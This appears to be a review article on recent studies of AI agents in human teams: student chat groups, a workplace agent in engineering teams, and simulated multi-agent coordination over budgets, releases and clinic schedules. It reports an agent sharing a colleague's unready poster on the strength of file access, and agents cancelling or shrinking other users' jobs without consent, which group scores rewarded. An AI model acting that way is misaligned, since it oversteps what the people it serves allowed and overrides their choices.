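Ju and Aral also found that human pairs who chatted more about personal matters produced more ads, while people who did so with an agent produced fewer and worse ones. People chose how to talk, so the chat may not have caused these differences. But the pattern makes sense, because an agent does not need encouragement and holds no grudges. Someone who skips the pleasantries with an agent probably loses nothing, but in a larger team that person also has human colleagues who may need those pleasantries.

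### Two students and an AI

Nia Nixon and colleagues studied such teams in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes their results in detail. Groups of students at the University of California, Irvine had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send a rescue team up a mountain for a stranded climber. Halfway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students each. The other 16 had two students and an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that was instructed to behave like a peer.

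The agent talked more than either student in all 16 groups, and its messages contained significantly less new information than theirs. The researchers also scored how far each student picked up on what others had said (responsivity) and how far others picked up on what that student said (social impact):

| Average per student | Three students | Two students and an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.098 | 0.065 |
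| Social impact | 0.099 | 0.068 |
| Sense of belonging | 5.27 | 4.58 |

Students with an AI in their group also felt less strongly that members shared influence equally. The difference in belonging was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The larger the AI's share of the conversation, the less valued students in its group felt (correlation of −0.52 across 16 groups).

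The groups with the agent had two people instead of three, a difference Nixon and colleagues acknowledge. Group size alone should have led each student in the smaller groups to talk more, but they talked less, which suggests that the agent crowded them out. A human member who talked that much and added that little might have done the same, but the experiment had no such group. The harm may therefore come more from the agent's talkativeness, which a designer could reduce, than from its being artificial.

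Nixon and colleagues found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of group changed during the conversation, and concluded that the social harm is immediate. But with 33 groups and 18 minutes of conversation, they could easily have missed a gradual change. Groups may also adjust over weeks. *Out of sync* (2026) followed people who worked with an AI teammate for five weeks, and reported that their view of the team's collaboration could improve even while they rated the agent's helpfulness low.

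Some other evidence is consistent with Nixon and colleagues' result. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), the AI member of a team of pilots spoke more often and for longer than the people did. Teams with an AI communicated less overall than all-human teams, and the difference grew as the task got harder.

An agent that helps people talk to each other may have a better effect. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) gave students from different disciplines an AI mediator called Spritz, which privately drew out each person's reasoning and showed the group the positions side by side. One student called it "a lubricant for team emotions". Students said it was easier to give way when an AI suggested it than when a teammate asked. These are impressions from a design exercise, and nobody measured whether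 the students responded to one another more.

### Unspoken rules at work

Established teams have more habits for an agent to disturb than student groups that meet once. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied such teams at a large technology company. The company put an agent into the group chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams over five months. The agent could act without being asked, for example by filing a bug after reading about it in the chat. The researchers all work for Google. Some of them built the agent, and others, who had not helped build it, interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

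One of these people had a poster in the team's shared folder that wasn't ready to show. When a colleague asked how it was going, they replied that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent then posted a link to it. A human colleague would probably have understood from this reply that the poster's creator had chosen not to show it yet. The agent had permission to open the file and apparently took that as permission to share it.

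The same kind of mistake affected how the agent treated documents and people:

- It read every file in a shared folder as current, and flagged differences between old and new versions as errors. One morning, developers arrived to find a pile of these comments and had to stop their work to deal with them.
- It tagged a team's vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs.
- It interrupted a lively debate to propose a meeting between two people who were happy to carry on in the chat. Somebody then had to turn down a meeting that neither of them had wanted.
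- It took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately criticised its tone.

Another failure came from a misread signal, like those that could break up the convoy. When someone asked for help in the chat, the agent often reacted first. Colleagues took this to mean that somebody was dealing with the problem and kept quiet, but the agent wasn't helping.

The agent also took instructions from several people, and one participant compared it to an intern with nine people telling them what to do. Team members disagreed about whether it should criticise them, praise them or use emojis, so behaviour that pleased one member annoyed another. Some moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent, and one suspected that their team was using its main chat less.

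It did have successes. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved it. It also persuaded two people who were dominating a channel with 1,500 members to move to a side thread. An agent can tell that two people are posting too much just by counting messages, but it needs some knowledge of the people in a debate to recognise that the debate is healthy.

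A study like this can establish that a kind of failure happens and explain how it comes about. The poster incident, for instance, showed that an agent can have access to a file without having permission to share it, which a designer might never have thought to test. Seventeen interviews can't establish how often such failures happen, especially since the interviewers deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent. Without comparison teams, the study also can't establish whether teams got more or less done with the agent. Nor can it confirm that people used the team chat less, because it didn't analyse the message logs. The company had also given the agent a lot of initiative to see how people would react, so an agent with less initiative might have caused fewer problems.

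### When everyone has their own agent

Giving each person an agent that answered only to them might remove some conflicts, but the agents would then have to settle the conflicts among themselves. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of this kind with a single agent that served everyone. The study used simulated users in 77 scenarios across four environments, with up to five recent models in each.

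In the first environment, between 4 and 16 researchers want an agent to run their jobs overnight on a shared computing budget. In one scenario, four people have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens (the units of text a model produces), but the budget is 100 million. In the second, programmers want their changes merged before a software release, and there isn't time to test them all. In the third, urgent patients call a clinic whose calendar is full, so the agent has to reschedule another patient's routine appointment. In the fourth, a group shares a food order or a booking, and one member has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

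These are the results for Claude Opus 5, where agents with separate users could message each other:

| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |
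| Group order or booking | Special request honoured | About twice as often as with separate agents | – |

The single agent had an advantage because it received every request directly, but missing information doesn't fully explain the separate agents' difficulties. In the clinic scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5's team failed to get some patients an appointment in time. In 80 per cent of those cases, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The failure was often because that agent had booked a later day instead of moving someone else's visit.

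With the shared budget, agents increasingly did nothing as the team grew. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents that took any action fell from 82 per cent in teams of four to 25 per cent in teams of 16. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A group score can therefore reward an agent for interference that would anger the person whose job it cancelled.

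Group orders failed largely because of timing. In at least 94 per cent of runs across four models, the special request reached the agent that placed the order. But that agent often ordered without reading its messages, so it had the request in view in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. Even agents that had the request in view honoured it only 56 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 19 to 36 per cent for those that didn't.

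More communication did not always improve results. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents succeeded more often when they couldn't message each other (81.0 per cent against 69.5 per cent, on the runs available for both conditions). They could still coordinate through a shared calendar and shared patient notes, so messages may have added little except distraction.

### Which fixes worked

Paliskara and colleagues then tried to fix each kind of team. For the computing budget, they added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with any version of the lead did better than teams without one. When the lead was instructed to rank jobs by value, Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent, but teams of 16 did not.

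In the software release, the lead and the other agents learned the release manager's order of priority, which supplied the weights in the sum at the start of this section. The lead began by dropping the last change on the list. These teams reached 97 per cent of the best possible value. Opus 5's agents did about as well without the lead as long as they knew the order, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the priorities.

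Letting only a lead place group orders hardly helped. The researchers reran orders that had failed and counted how many now honoured the request. With a lead, 47.4 per cent of Opus 5's reruns succeeded, against 45.5 per cent when nothing changed. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1 per cent. Also requiring agents to acknowledge each other's notes raised it to 78.9 per cent, though this last gain could be due to chance. The reading and acknowledgement requirements resemble the closed-loop communication of good human teams.

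For the clinic, the researchers again used different instructions. They told the agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's teams then succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent. This comparison somewhat overstates the teams' advantage, because the single agent did not get these instructions.

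The researchers tested all these fixes on the scenarios where they had already seen the failures, so a new task would probably need its own diagnosis first. The simulated users also could not step in as real users might, for example by phoning the person responsible when their job is cancelled, or by checking a group dinner order before it goes in.

### Consent and guidelines

An office may have no release manager to set the order, and people may disagree about whose work comes first. Qadri and colleagues emphasize consent more. They recommend that teams decide for themselves whether to adopt an agent, and that the agent start with narrow tasks and gain more freedom to act unprompted as it proves reliable.

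The agent in the study already had some protections of this kind. Every member had signed an agreement before it joined, and it could start private conversations only with people on a list the team had approved. But one participant couldn't remember anyone agreeing to private messages from it, and another felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us". A team administrator set the agent's default access, and colleagues may never have learned what the administrator chose.

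Asking just before acting would resolve some of these cases. If the agent had asked the poster's author before sharing the link, the author would have said no. But in a group the agent also has to know whom to ask, because the colleague who wanted to hear about the poster would have said yes.

Giving an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable is a plausible idea. A few of the teams tried it informally by confining the agent to low-risk work, but nobody compared them with teams that didn't. Success on easy tasks may also be a poor guide to what an agent can handle next. One participant said the agent was great at debugging but got the social norms wrong, a combination people rarely see in a human colleague.

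Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) offer the broadest set of remedies in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*. They drew up 27 guidelines from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 empirical papers, then cut them to 24 after consulting ten more experts. Some apply to the agent, which should tell teammates what it can and cannot do and adjust how much initiative it takes to suit the way the team works. Others apply to people, who should correct an agent that strays from the team's goals, or to the organisation, which should audit its mixed teams from time to time. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* similarly advises, from the company's own practice, that people and agents should agree on who does what, work in the same threads and have written descriptions of the agents' roles.

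Neither set of advice has been tested with working teams. The ten experts judged whether Yurrita and colleagues' guidelines were clear, relevant and useful for generating ideas, which is a reasonable check on the wording but little evidence about the results of following them. The guidelines for agents also work only if the underlying model can follow them. Instructing the agent to fit in with the way the team works would not have stopped it from sharing the poster unless it could also tell that the author wasn't ready.
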